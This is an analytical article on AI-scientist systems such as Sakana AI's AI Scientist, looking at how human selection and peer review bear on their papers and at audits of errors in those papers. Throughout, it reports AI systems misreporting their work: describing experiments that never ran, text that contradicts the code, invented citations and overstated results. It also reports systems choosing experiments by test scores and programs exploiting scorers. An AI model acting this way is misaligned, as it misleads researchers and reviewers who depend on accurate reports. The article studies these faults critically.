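| 3% | 3% | 26% | 52% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Over 99% |

A system that succeeds three times in a hundred would have an even chance of producing at least one good paper in 24 independent runs. But Sakana AI's 24 drafts came from one idea and at most eight experimental attempts, so they were not independent. A flaw in an experiment would affect every draft based on it. With eight independent attempts, a success rate *q* of 10 per cent would give a 57 per cent chance of at least one good paper.

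Filtering at several stages has a much larger effect than choosing among finished papers. Suppose that one in five ideas is good, one in five experiments on a good idea works, and one in five drafts of a working experiment is fit to submit. A single unfiltered run succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a perfect judge instead picks a good idea from 25, a working experiment from eight attempts and a good draft from 24, each stage needs only one success, and the overall chance rises to about 83 per cent. Without selection between stages, it would take more than 200 complete runs to have the same chance of producing at least one good paper.

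Real judges make mistakes, especially about untested ideas. Someone who picked a finished paper at random would submit a good one with probability *q*, however many runs there were, so more runs help only if someone can tell good work from bad.

Sakana AI's researchers seem to have had some of this ability, but it is hard to say how much. In the technical report, they judged that one of their three submissions deserved acceptance at a workshop, the same one the reviewers had favoured. A month earlier, though, the company had written that all three might qualify. It published both opinions after the scores were known, so neither is a fair test.

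In TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called the results "a bit misleading" because people had picked the outputs they thought might be accepted. He thought the experiment showed that humans and AI can be effective together, but not that AI can make scientific progress alone.

### Sakana AI's defence of selection

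Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who reviews many students' work and decides which is ready for peer review. They also compare choosing ideas to deciding which experiments to fund. This is sound as an argument about authorship, because Sakana AI's researchers did not write the work they submitted, just as a professor who forwards a student's paper unchanged has not written it.

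The comparison works less well as an argument about automation. A research group depends on its professor's judgement as well as its students' work, so it would still need the professor if software replaced the students. The system made many smaller judgements itself, such as which experiment to extend, but people decided which ideas and papers had value.

Yamada and colleagues also defend the filtering by arguing that without it, the same papers would have appeared in the same form, only along with others and at a greater total cost. This is right, since discarding one draft does not change the words of another, but the extra cost could be very large. The system made an average of ten experimental attempts and about twelve drafts for each of the three chosen ideas. At that rate, all 161 ideas would have required about 1,600 attempts and produced about 2,000 drafts, and someone would still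 have had to find the good ones.

The technical report responds that the researchers could have avoided even this final selection by sending every paper to peer review, but did not want to. Doing so would only have passed the selection to other people, and the workshop, which had 43 papers to review, could not have handled hundreds more.

Ideally, software would choose the papers itself, and Sakana AI's automated reviewer was a candidate for this. Yamada and colleagues report that it rated all three submissions below the acceptance threshold by the standards of a leading conference. After they adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it rated one above the threshold, the same one that the human reviewers had favoured. The result is encouraging, but people had already narrowed 37 drafts to these three.

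The program's error rates suggest that it would have been poor at picking good drafts from a larger pile. On submissions to ICLR 2025, it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17 per cent of those that the conference had accepted. If one draft in ten were good enough and the same error rates applied, only about 15 per cent of the drafts it accepted would be good enough, compared with 10 per cent if drafts were picked at random. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the error rates come from conference submissions rather than AI-written drafts.

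If software could make this judgement reliably, the objection to selection would be much weaker. A system that fails nine times in ten is wasteful, but if it can recognise its successes, it does not need a person to pick them out. Software can already do this for tasks where a program can measure the result. For research without such a measure, *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a plasma-physics paper, argues that people should remain responsible for judging which conjectures deserve sustained computing power. One reason it gives, citing earlier work, is that the ideas AI agents select rarely hold up in practice. The argument is partly about how scientists should organise research, so it does not show that software will never be able to make such judgements.

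Sakana AI's researchers tested whether their system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review. They acknowledge that the test could not measure how often the system succeeds, and left that to future work. Workshop reviewers favoured one of the three submissions, but one in three is a poor estimate of the success rate because people had selected those three from 37 drafts. Without that selection, the rate would probably have been well below one in three. To measure it, the researchers would have had to submit drafts at random, including ones they knew to be bad.

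## What acceptance by reviewers shows about a paper

People at all three companies chose which papers to submit, but they did not choose the reviewers, so acceptance is evidence of a paper's quality from outside the company. The strength of that evidence depends on how many papers the venue accepts and how reliably its reviewers tell good work from bad.

### The workshop test as an experiment

Sakana AI's test, with three papers in a pool of 43, is the best controlled of the companies' experiments. Yamada and colleagues report that reviewers knew a few submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. (According to one passage in the technical report, reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, which contradicts its description of the procedure.) The warning may have made some reviewers more suspicious and others more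 curious, and the opt-out may have removed those least sympathetic to AI-generated papers.

The paper on the training penalty scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions, or about 19th out of 43. The workshop accepted 70 per cent, or about 30 papers. Sakana AI defines "passing" as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, so its claim is about the scores, not an acceptance decision. The lack of a meta-review matters fairly little, because to reject the paper the organisers would have had to overrule scores well within the range they usually accepted.

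The other two papers were not accepted, and one acceptance in three is not much at such a venue. The information scientist Jodi Schneider said in Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student would do as well there. If each paper had the average 70 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted 97 per cent of the time. If the papers were much weaker and each had a 30 per cent chance, at least one would still be accepted about two times in three. The result therefore doesn't show whether the AI-written papers were about as good as the other submissions or a good deal worse. Sakana AI's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the ICLR main conference.

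The technical report by Yamada and colleagues reprints only two of the three reviews of the successful paper, because the third reviewer did not reply to a request for permission. The reviewer who gave the 7 wrote a detailed report and stated a confidence of 4 out of 5. The other published review, with a 6, has two short paragraphs, and the first only summarises the paper. This reviewer stated a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper". One of the three favourable scores therefore carries little weight by the reviewer's own account.

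nightingal3 (2025), a language-model researcher outside the workshop, gave the same paper 2 out of 10 in the blog post *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*. The blogger objected mainly to the paper's central idea, a penalty that discourages the network's internal state from changing between one symbol and the next. A state that never changes would satisfy the penalty perfectly, but such a network would ignore its input. The reviewer who gave the 7 had noticed the same gap and asked for more intuition about why the penalty should work, but treated this as a suggestion for improvement. Knowing that software had written the paper may have lowered the blogger's score, but two competent readers still saw the same weakness and scored the paper five points apart.

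### The most that an acceptance can add

An acceptance rate alone sets a limit on how much anyone can learn from an acceptance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(good | accepted) = P(good) × P(accepted | good) / P(accepted)

Here P(good) is the probability, before review, that the paper is good, P(accepted) is the venue's acceptance rate, and P(accepted | good) is the chance that the venue accepts a good paper. Because P(accepted | good) is at most 1, acceptance can multiply the probability that a typical submission to the venue is good by at most 1 / P(accepted).

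Suppose a workshop receives 100 papers, of which 10 are good, and accepts 70. Even if the reviewers accept all 10 good papers, they also accept 60 others. An accepted paper then has a 14 per cent chance of being good (10 in 70), compared with 10 per cent before review.

The threshold for acceptance is higher at selective venues. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025. ACL accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for its main conference in 2025, the year of Zochi's paper. That rate is slightly lower than the 21.3 per cent that Intology quoted from the year before.

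| Venue | Acceptance rate | Largest possible factor | A 10% chance becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's workshop, ICLR 2025 | 70% | 1.43 | 14% |
| ICLR 2025 main conference | 32% | 3.1 | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2025 main track | 24.5% | 4.1 | 41% |
| ACL main conference, 2024 | 21.3% | 4.7 | 47% |
| ACL main conference, 2025 | About 20.5% | 4.9 | 49% |

The condition that the submission is typical matters because a venue may accept AI-written papers less often than others, in which case the relevant rate is the one for AI-written papers. If that rate were one in ten, the largest possible factor would be 10, and an acceptance could mean much more. Sakana AI had one of three papers accepted, which would give a factor of 3, but three papers are far too few to establish a rate.

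Carl's full-length paper went to a workshop track. Such tracks usually accept 60 to 80 per cent of submissions, so acceptance can multiply the probability that a paper is good by at most 1.25 to 1.67. The evidence from Carl's tiny papers is weaker still, because reviewers on average recommended rejecting them, which counts against the papers.

Zochi has the strongest result, because its paper's meta-review score was in the top 8.2 per cent of submissions, according to Intology's announcement in the forum post *zochi publishes a paper*. A score that high could in principle make the paper 12 times as likely to be good. But such an estimate assumes that reviewers never reject good papers, and they often do.

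### How often two committees agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to measure how often their decisions differed. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. In the larger 2021 experiment, neither committee knew that the other existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that these committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent.

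In 2021, committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35 per cent of them. The actual committees disagreed on clearly fewer. Still, when one committee accepted a paper, there was a 50.6 per cent chance that the other would reject it. About half of the conference's accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had run the process again.

When the organisers later showed senior committee members what the other committee had decided, 48 per cent of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

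In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed the 2014 NeurIPS data and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between a paper's score and its later citation count. Citations are in many ways a poor measure of quality, but this result is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between a score of 6 and a score of 7.

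Both experiments took place at NeurIPS, but Sakana AI and Autoscience submitted to ICLR workshops. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR's main-conference reviews from 2017 to 2025 by simulating a second committee. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the 23.0 per cent measured at NeurIPS in 2021. Workshops have had no comparable experiment.

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Their evidence includes the papers that NeurIPS picks out for talks or "spotlights". Among the duplicated papers, one committee chose 29 for this and the other chose 25, with only three in common. A paper picked by one committee had an 11 per cent chance of being picked by the other, compared with 3 per cent for papers in general. It was therefore 3.6 times as likely to be picked, whereas perfect agreement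 between the committees would have made it more than 30 times as likely. For ordinary acceptance, the factor was 2.2, and perfect agreement would have given 4.4.

Selection for a talk at NeurIPS carried more information about a paper than acceptance did, but far less than its rarity suggests. The same is probably true of Zochi's place in the top 8.2 per cent, though the comparison is rough because NeurIPS chooses talks partly for their broad appeal, while Zochi's rank comes from a review score.

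### From 10 per cent to 24 per cent

The experiment of 2021 also makes it possible to work out what a typical main-conference acceptance is worth. These are the decisions on the 764 papers whose authors did not withdraw them:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

If the first committee was always right, the second wrongly rejected 107 of 206 good papers, a false negative rate of 0.52, and wrongly accepted 96 of the 558 others, a false positive rate of 0.17. Yamada and colleagues use these figures in their *Nature* article as the error rates of human reviewers.

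If 1,000 papers each have a 10 per cent chance of being good, reviewers with these error rates would accept about 48 of the 100 good papers and 153 of the 900 others. Acceptance therefore raises the probability that a paper is good from 10 to 24 per cent, but about three in four of the 201 accepted papers are still not good.

The chance after acceptance depends heavily on the chance before review. Acceptance raises a 3 per cent chance to 8 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance to 55 per cent. The companies' papers start with a higher chance because people selected them before submission, but nobody has measured how much higher. At the workshop, which accepted 70 per cent of submissions, acceptance could not have raised a 10 per cent chance above 14 per cent, however well the reviewers did their work.

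"Good" in this calculation means only that a second committee also accepted the paper. Both committees can miss a programming error or favour a paper because its idea is fashionable. The 24 per cent is therefore the chance that the paper would be accepted again. The chance that its results are correct could be higher or lower.

### What reviewers do not see

Reviewers mostly judge a finished document. At the workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's paper, they did not see the experiment logs, the discarded drafts or the ideas that people had not chosen. They also did not check the paper against the code that produced its results.

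The most favourable reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, discussed a penalty on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, because that is what the paper appears to describe. But the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the input symbols, so the reviewer assessed a method that the system never ran. Sakana AI's researchers found this mismatch, and the overlap between training and test data, when they examined the code.

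Conferences do not expect reviewers to do this kind of checking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. They add that the growth in submissions has made qualified reviewers harder to find, so some reviewers are inexperienced or work in another area. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, only reviewers who chose the highest confidence level claimed to have checked the mathematics and other details carefully. Checking AI-written work thoroughly is also slow, as Sakana AI's researchers acknowledged in the abstract of their workshop talk on *The AI Scientist-v2*.

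Reviewers also cannot tell how many other papers the same system has submitted. At a false positive rate of 0.17, a developer that sent four substandard papers to a main conference would have a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that, because papers are cheap to generate, a developer could report only the acceptances. Each of the three companies has at least once also reported how many papers it submitted.

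### The case for peer review

Part of the argument for using peer review is that human authors benefit from the same lenient reviewers and lucky decisions. The field already judges people by peer review, so using it for AI systems allows a direct comparison. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility" for automated researchers just as it does for human ones.

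Blind review also largely keeps the developer's reputation, and any prejudice against AI, from influencing the decision. The main alternative for open-ended work is to have the researchers who originally posed a question grade an AI system's attempt at it, but this loses the advantage of blind review because the graders know an AI system did the work. Reviewers also assess a whole piece of work, including whether the question was worth asking, while most benchmarks for research agents measure performance on a task that someone else has defined. Yamada and colleagues call submission to blind review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system.

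However, an acceptance is less informative about an AI system than about a person. Schneider told Scientific American that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. The AI Scientist took up to 15 hours and cost about $140, according to Jeff Clune, one of its developers. The effort of writing a paper limits how often a person can try, which has helped make acceptance informative about the author, but a system that can produce a paper overnight can try many more times.

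Researchers also give some acceptances more weight than others when people write the papers. In *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026), Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, says that not all scientists would count the workshop paper as "an actual peer-reviewed article". Peer review at a main conference is a reasonable test of whether one paper meets the field's ordinary standard, if the developer discloses every submission. A workshop acceptance supports only the weaker claim that the paper was not obviously worse than most of the workshop's submissions.

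### Software as the reviewer

Papers that are cheap to produce also create more reviewing than people can do. Sakana AI has tried to pass some of this work to a language model. Its Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper, then acts as an area chair and decides whether to accept it. Yamada and colleagues tested it on past ICLR submissions and concluded that it performs about as well as human reviewers.

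Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers that it rejects. A paper counts as "good" for the program if ICLR accepted it, and for the human reviewers if the other NeurIPS committee accepted it.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
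| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The human committee and the program have nearly the same average accuracy, but they make different errors. The committee rejected half of the good papers and accepted few of the bad ones, while the program accepted most of the good papers and about half of the bad ones. An acceptance by the program is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is good. At the program's 2025 error rates, it raises a 10 per cent chance that a paper is good to 15 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for an acceptance by the committee. The 2025 figures are more reliable because the model could not have seen those papers and decisions in its training data.

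Yamada and colleagues also report that the program beat human reviewers on the F1 score, but most of its lead comes from a difference between the samples. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers accepted, and it rises with the proportion of good papers in the sample. The program scored 0.62 on older ICLR papers and 0.67 on those from 2025, while people scored 0.49 on NeurIPS papers. The proportion of good papers was 35 and 44 per cent in the ICLR samples and 27 per cent at NeurIPS. With the NeurIPS proportion, the program's error rates would give it an F1 of about 0.54 or 0.51. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison between the two conferences is inexact.

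### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference for papers with an AI system as first author. It accepted work from all sciences and allowed human co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another AI-scientist system, calls the conference the first venue to require AI authorship. That system's developers submitted a paper there.

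*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the conference selected papers. The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19 per cent of the complete submissions. This is about as selective as ACL, but it does not show that the papers were of similar quality, because they competed only with other AI-led work.

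The three models had the same instructions but scored papers very differently. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. On the papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5 and Claude differed from the human score by about one point on average, and Gemini by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results. The models did catch some errors that a hurried person might miss, including a statistic that had one value in the text and another in a table. Since the human experts saw only papers that the models had already rated highly, the results cannot show how many good papers the models turned down.

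The organisers also ran an automated search for every cited work. Only 111 of the 253 submissions (44 per cent) had no suspicious references. Some flagged references may be real works that the search missed, but authors reported that their AI systems had invented many citations and overstated weak results.

Authors had to declare how much of each stage AI had done. In 23.3 per cent of submissions, they attributed at least 95 per cent of the work to AI at every stage, from hypothesis to manuscript. Among accepted papers the share was 14.9 per cent. These percentages imply that the conference accepted about seven of 59 submissions with that much AI work, or 12 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent of the rest. The gap is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and authors reported their own use of AI. Bianchi and colleagues take it as a sign that the better papers tended to have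 more human involvement, which was greatest in forming hypotheses and designing experiments.

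## Errors in the papers and the code behind them

Sakana AI's researchers compared each of their three submissions with the code behind it. Their technical report (Yamada et al.) reprints the papers with comments in the margins and separate reviews of the text and the code. The comments identify serious faults in the accepted paper as well as in the two that the workshop's reviewers rejected.

### What the successful paper tested

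The paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows what "walk", "jump" and "jump twice" mean can also follow the instruction "walk twice". Neural networks often struggle with this, and the system's idea was to improve them by adding a penalty during training.

The network was an LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state after each symbol. The paper defines the penalty as the average squared change in the hidden state from one symbol to the next:

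*L*(comp) = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ ‖*h*(*t* + 1) − *h*(*t*)‖²

Here *h*(*t*) is the hidden state after symbol *t*, and *T* is the number of symbols. Training minimises the network's task error plus λ times this penalty. According to the paper, small changes in the hidden state encourage "additive" representations, a simple form of compositionality.

The network had to evaluate expressions such as 3+4 and 7\*2, with 1,000 examples for training and 200 for testing. Without the penalty, it answered about 84 per cent of the test questions correctly. Raising λ made the hidden state steadier, according to the paper, but did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The paper concludes that such a penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalisation.

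The system ran none of the tests in its proposal, including the standard benchmarks SCAN and COGS. The arithmetic was also simpler than the paper suggests. The introduction mentions nested expressions, but the data-generating code that Yamada and colleagues reprint only joins two single digits with one operator. "Operator complexity" apparently meant a wider choice of operators.

The code penalised the embeddings instead of the hidden state, which also changes what the result means. A symbol's embedding is the same wherever the symbol appears, so the penalty pulls the embeddings of 3, + and 4 towards each other whenever those symbols are neighbours. Since every digit sits next to an operator, a strong enough penalty would make all the embeddings similar. That could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to compositionality. The negative result applies only to this penalty, and the one in the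 paper's equation remains untested.

### Why the overlap between training and test data matters

The program drew the training and test sets at random from the same small pool, although according to the paper the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training". Sakana AI's researchers generated the data ten times, using addition and multiplication, and found that on average about 57 per cent of the test set also appeared in the training set.

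Suppose a network trains on 3+4, 3\*5 and 7+2. If the test includes 3+4, the network can answer from memory, as a lookup table could, without doing any arithmetic. A test of new combinations has to include problems like 7\*2, whose parts all appeared in training but never in that combination, so a lookup table would fail.

The true overlap was probably far above 57 per cent. The code uses the digits 1 to 9, so each operator allows 81 expressions and two operators allow 162. The chance that 1,000 random training draws all miss a particular expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2 per cent, so nearly every test question would have appeared in training. With four operators, the share would still be about 95 per cent. The researchers seem to have counted each repeated test question once but divided by all 200. On average, 200 random draws from 162 expressions contain about 115 different ones,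 and 115 divided by 200 is 57.5 per cent.

So the experiment measured how well the network had learned its training examples. At 84 per cent accuracy, it got about one question in six wrong, although it had been trained on almost all of them. The results can't show whether the penalty helps with new combinations, because the test contained hardly any.

Yamada and colleagues nevertheless called the paper technically sound. In their own review, they scored it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by conference standards. That seems generous, because the overlap removes the support for the paper's main conclusion.

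### Results that the text misreports

Some of the paper's statements conflict with its own figures. One experiment added an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh all the symbols when it produces an answer. The text and caption describe the two versions as similarly accurate, but the figure shows 100 per cent accuracy with attention, far above the plain LSTM. When Sakana AI's researchers reran the code, they got 100 per cent with attention and 85 per cent without it. They then replaced the digits with the numbers 10 to 19, and accuracy fell to 56 per cent with attention and zero without it, so the perfect score had depended heavily on the task being easy.

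According to another passage, larger embeddings did not consistently help, but the figure shows accuracy rising and then levelling off. A caption about harder expressions describes a fall in validation accuracy, but the chart plots a rise in validation loss, a mistake that barely changes the meaning. The list of training settings includes penalty weights that the system never tried and an activation function that the code does not use.

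The paper also credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Sakana AI called such citation errors embarrassing. This one doesn't affect the results, and a specialist would spot it at once, but finding the overlap requires the code.

### The two rejected papers

The paper on wrong labels examines how they affect calibration, the match between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. It reports that temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a network's confidence after training, "provided limited improvements". However, the system never tested temperature scaling, which its code defined but did not use. Yamada and colleagues think the writing model drew on the plans and the unused code and wrote as though the experiment had been run.

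The figure meant to compare such corrections actually compares two kinds of network. The text gives an accuracy of about 85 per cent without wrong labels, but the figure shows 75. The text also gives a calibration error of up to 0.35, whereas the figure peaks at about 0.24. The paper reports 100 training passes through the data, but the code made 20 or 30. The paper also has duplicate figures, and question marks in place of citations. One reviewer thought it was a late draft. Another complained that its central claim had no clear connection to the experiments.

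The crop-pest paper is presented as a study of why image classifiers fail on real farms, but the system tested nothing on a farm. It blurred and shifted existing pictures and changed their brightness. The paper gives the dataset's size as 25,126 images, although people had cut it to about a tenth of that to save time. A section on "multi-dataset training" describes separate networks that the system trained on satellite pictures, medical images and everyday photographs, and draws conclusions about pests from them.

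An earlier version of the pest code did train one network on all three extra datasets, with a component meant to help it adapt from one to another, but that version failed to run successfully. The system chose a simpler program that ran without errors, but the paper kept wording from the more ambitious plan. The search procedure makes this more likely because it rejects code that crashes.

In all three papers, the code runs a different experiment from the intended one described in the text. Some of the code was correct. Sakana AI's researchers checked the function that measures calibration error against a standard library, and the results agreed apart from tiny numerical differences. The pest study's robustness score also matched its description.

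### What a reader needs in order to find the errors

These faults differ greatly in how easy they are to find, which matters because reviewers usually work from the PDF.

| What the reader needs | Examples from Sakana AI's three papers |
|---|---|
| The PDF alone | Text that contradicts a figure; conclusions without results; duplicate figures; question marks in place of citations |
| The PDF and knowledge of the field | The LSTM credited to a textbook; a related-work section that plays down earlier studies of wrong labels |
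| The code and data | Test questions repeated from training; a penalty on the embeddings; temperature scaling that never ran; false training settings |
| The record of the whole run | The abandoned attempt to train on several datasets together |

The two rejected papers had many faults visible on the page, and the reviewers found several. The accepted paper looked cleaner, and its worst faults were in the code. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but selection could easily produce one. If people and software discard drafts with visible faults, the remaining drafts will look better, but their experiments may not be better.

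Outside researchers audited other AI-written work in 2025. Their tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the audits still show where errors arise and who could have caught them.

### Faults on the page and borrowed ideas

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o. They gave it a template for a simple film-recommendation algorithm and asked for ways to reduce the algorithm's energy use. Four of the seven manuscripts it produced had obvious faults, such as missing figures, repeated passages or a conclusion that read "Conclusions Here".

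The system also labelled all ten of its ideas novel, as well as the two that people had supplied. Several were already well known, including micro-batching, which splits training data into very small groups, and "e-fold cross-validation", a method for testing a model with fewer repetitions. Papers using that name were in the database the system searched, but its manuscript cited none of them.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for unacknowledged borrowing more systematically. They asked 13 experts to examine 40 AI-written research proposals and ten papers from the first AI Scientist. The experts rated each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two existing papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it combined two or three existing papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism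 and asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to confirm the ratings.

The original authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent. The share rises to 36 per cent if cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them are included. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases. Existing methods often appeared in new wording. For example, one proposal used the term "resonance graph" for the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

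Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which could have made them too ready to find it. Checking with the original authors, who lowered a rating by two points or more in four cases, corrects for some of this bias. But Gupta and Pruthi did not put human-written proposals through the same search, so the 24 per cent doesn't show that AI systems borrow more often than people do.

Automated plagiarism checks did poorly. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 existing papers. A language model given both the disguised version and its source recognised the match about 89 per cent of the time. When it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, as The AI Scientist does, accuracy fell to 51 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Neither Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, nor OpenScholar, an academic search tool, caught any of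 the 36 cases it received. The main difficulty was finding the source paper, and a reviewer who doesn't already know that paper has the same problem.

### Faults in the experiments

Beel and colleagues also compared the manuscripts with the experiments. Of the 12 ideas, five never produced a working program. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. (These need not be the four with visible faults.)

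The experiment on e-fold cross-validation ran, but the system left the setting at 2 throughout instead of comparing 2, 3, 4 and 5 as planned. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The manuscript presented the new method as more accurate, which Beel and colleagues consider impossible because the method, by design, can only save computing time. Another manuscript claimed success because training time had dropped from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

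The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It gave some valid reasons, such as the use of one small dataset, but missed the flawed results. Beel and colleagues tested the system on one topic with one template, so the failure rates they found may not carry over to other subjects.

Two broader assessments also identified experiments as the weak part. *MLR-Bench* (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and reported that coding agents produced invented or invalid results in 80 per cent of cases. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 28 papers from five AI-scientist systems and argued that the main bottleneck was carrying out and verifying experiments.

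### Choices that leave no trace in the paper

A result can mislead because of what the system tried and discarded, even if the program is correct and its output is accurately reported. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, for such choices. The experiments use a task invented for the study, so that it could not have been in the language models' training data. In this task, a program must accept or reject a row of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol".

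To check whether the systems had trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A system that had not trained on those labels should then score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest that it had. They found no sign of such training. However, both systems sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, in some cases to save time, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this. Some of these runs scored above the expected limit because they had replaced the difficult test with a different one.

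In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When The AI Scientist-v2 saw the best previous score on each dataset, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list. The researchers also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and made one look worse than the other. They found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the flattering one, though the systems' choices were often arbitrary.

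The clearest problem was how the systems chose which experiment to report. Researchers are supposed to compare methods on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. A sound selection procedure would still have picked the same experiment, but both systems tended to favour experiments with high test scores, even when the training and validation results were poor.

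This effect grows with the number of experiments a system can choose from. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the system tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4 per cent on average. A paper that reports only this method shows an improvement of more than two points that is due entirely to chance. Every number in the paper is accurate, and rerunning the program on the same test data would give the same score.

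Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect the four kinds of fault. It classified 51 per cent of cases correctly from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. This would help a good deal, but the model still misjudged about one case in four when it had them.

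### What had improved by 2026

The most detailed recent audit is from Google. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 papers from five systems, including The AI Scientist-v2 and Google's own ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer engineering problems, such as reducing the cost of sending data between cloud servers. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between them come mainly from their scaffolds.

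The audit has four checks. It reruns the submitted program and compares its score with the one in the paper, allowing a margin of at least 1 per cent for random variation. It looks up every reference in academic databases. Language models then judge whether the method section matches the code and whether the program breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting how the scorer works.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Invented references | Method matches code | Program breaks task rules |
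|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 (not comparable) | 10 of 15 (not comparable) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The scores cover 12 papers per system because results on one task depend on the speed of the hardware. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing Sakana AI's system with the others on the last two checks. Its instructions were written for training neural networks, and the researchers had to rewrite many of them to make the system work on these problems.

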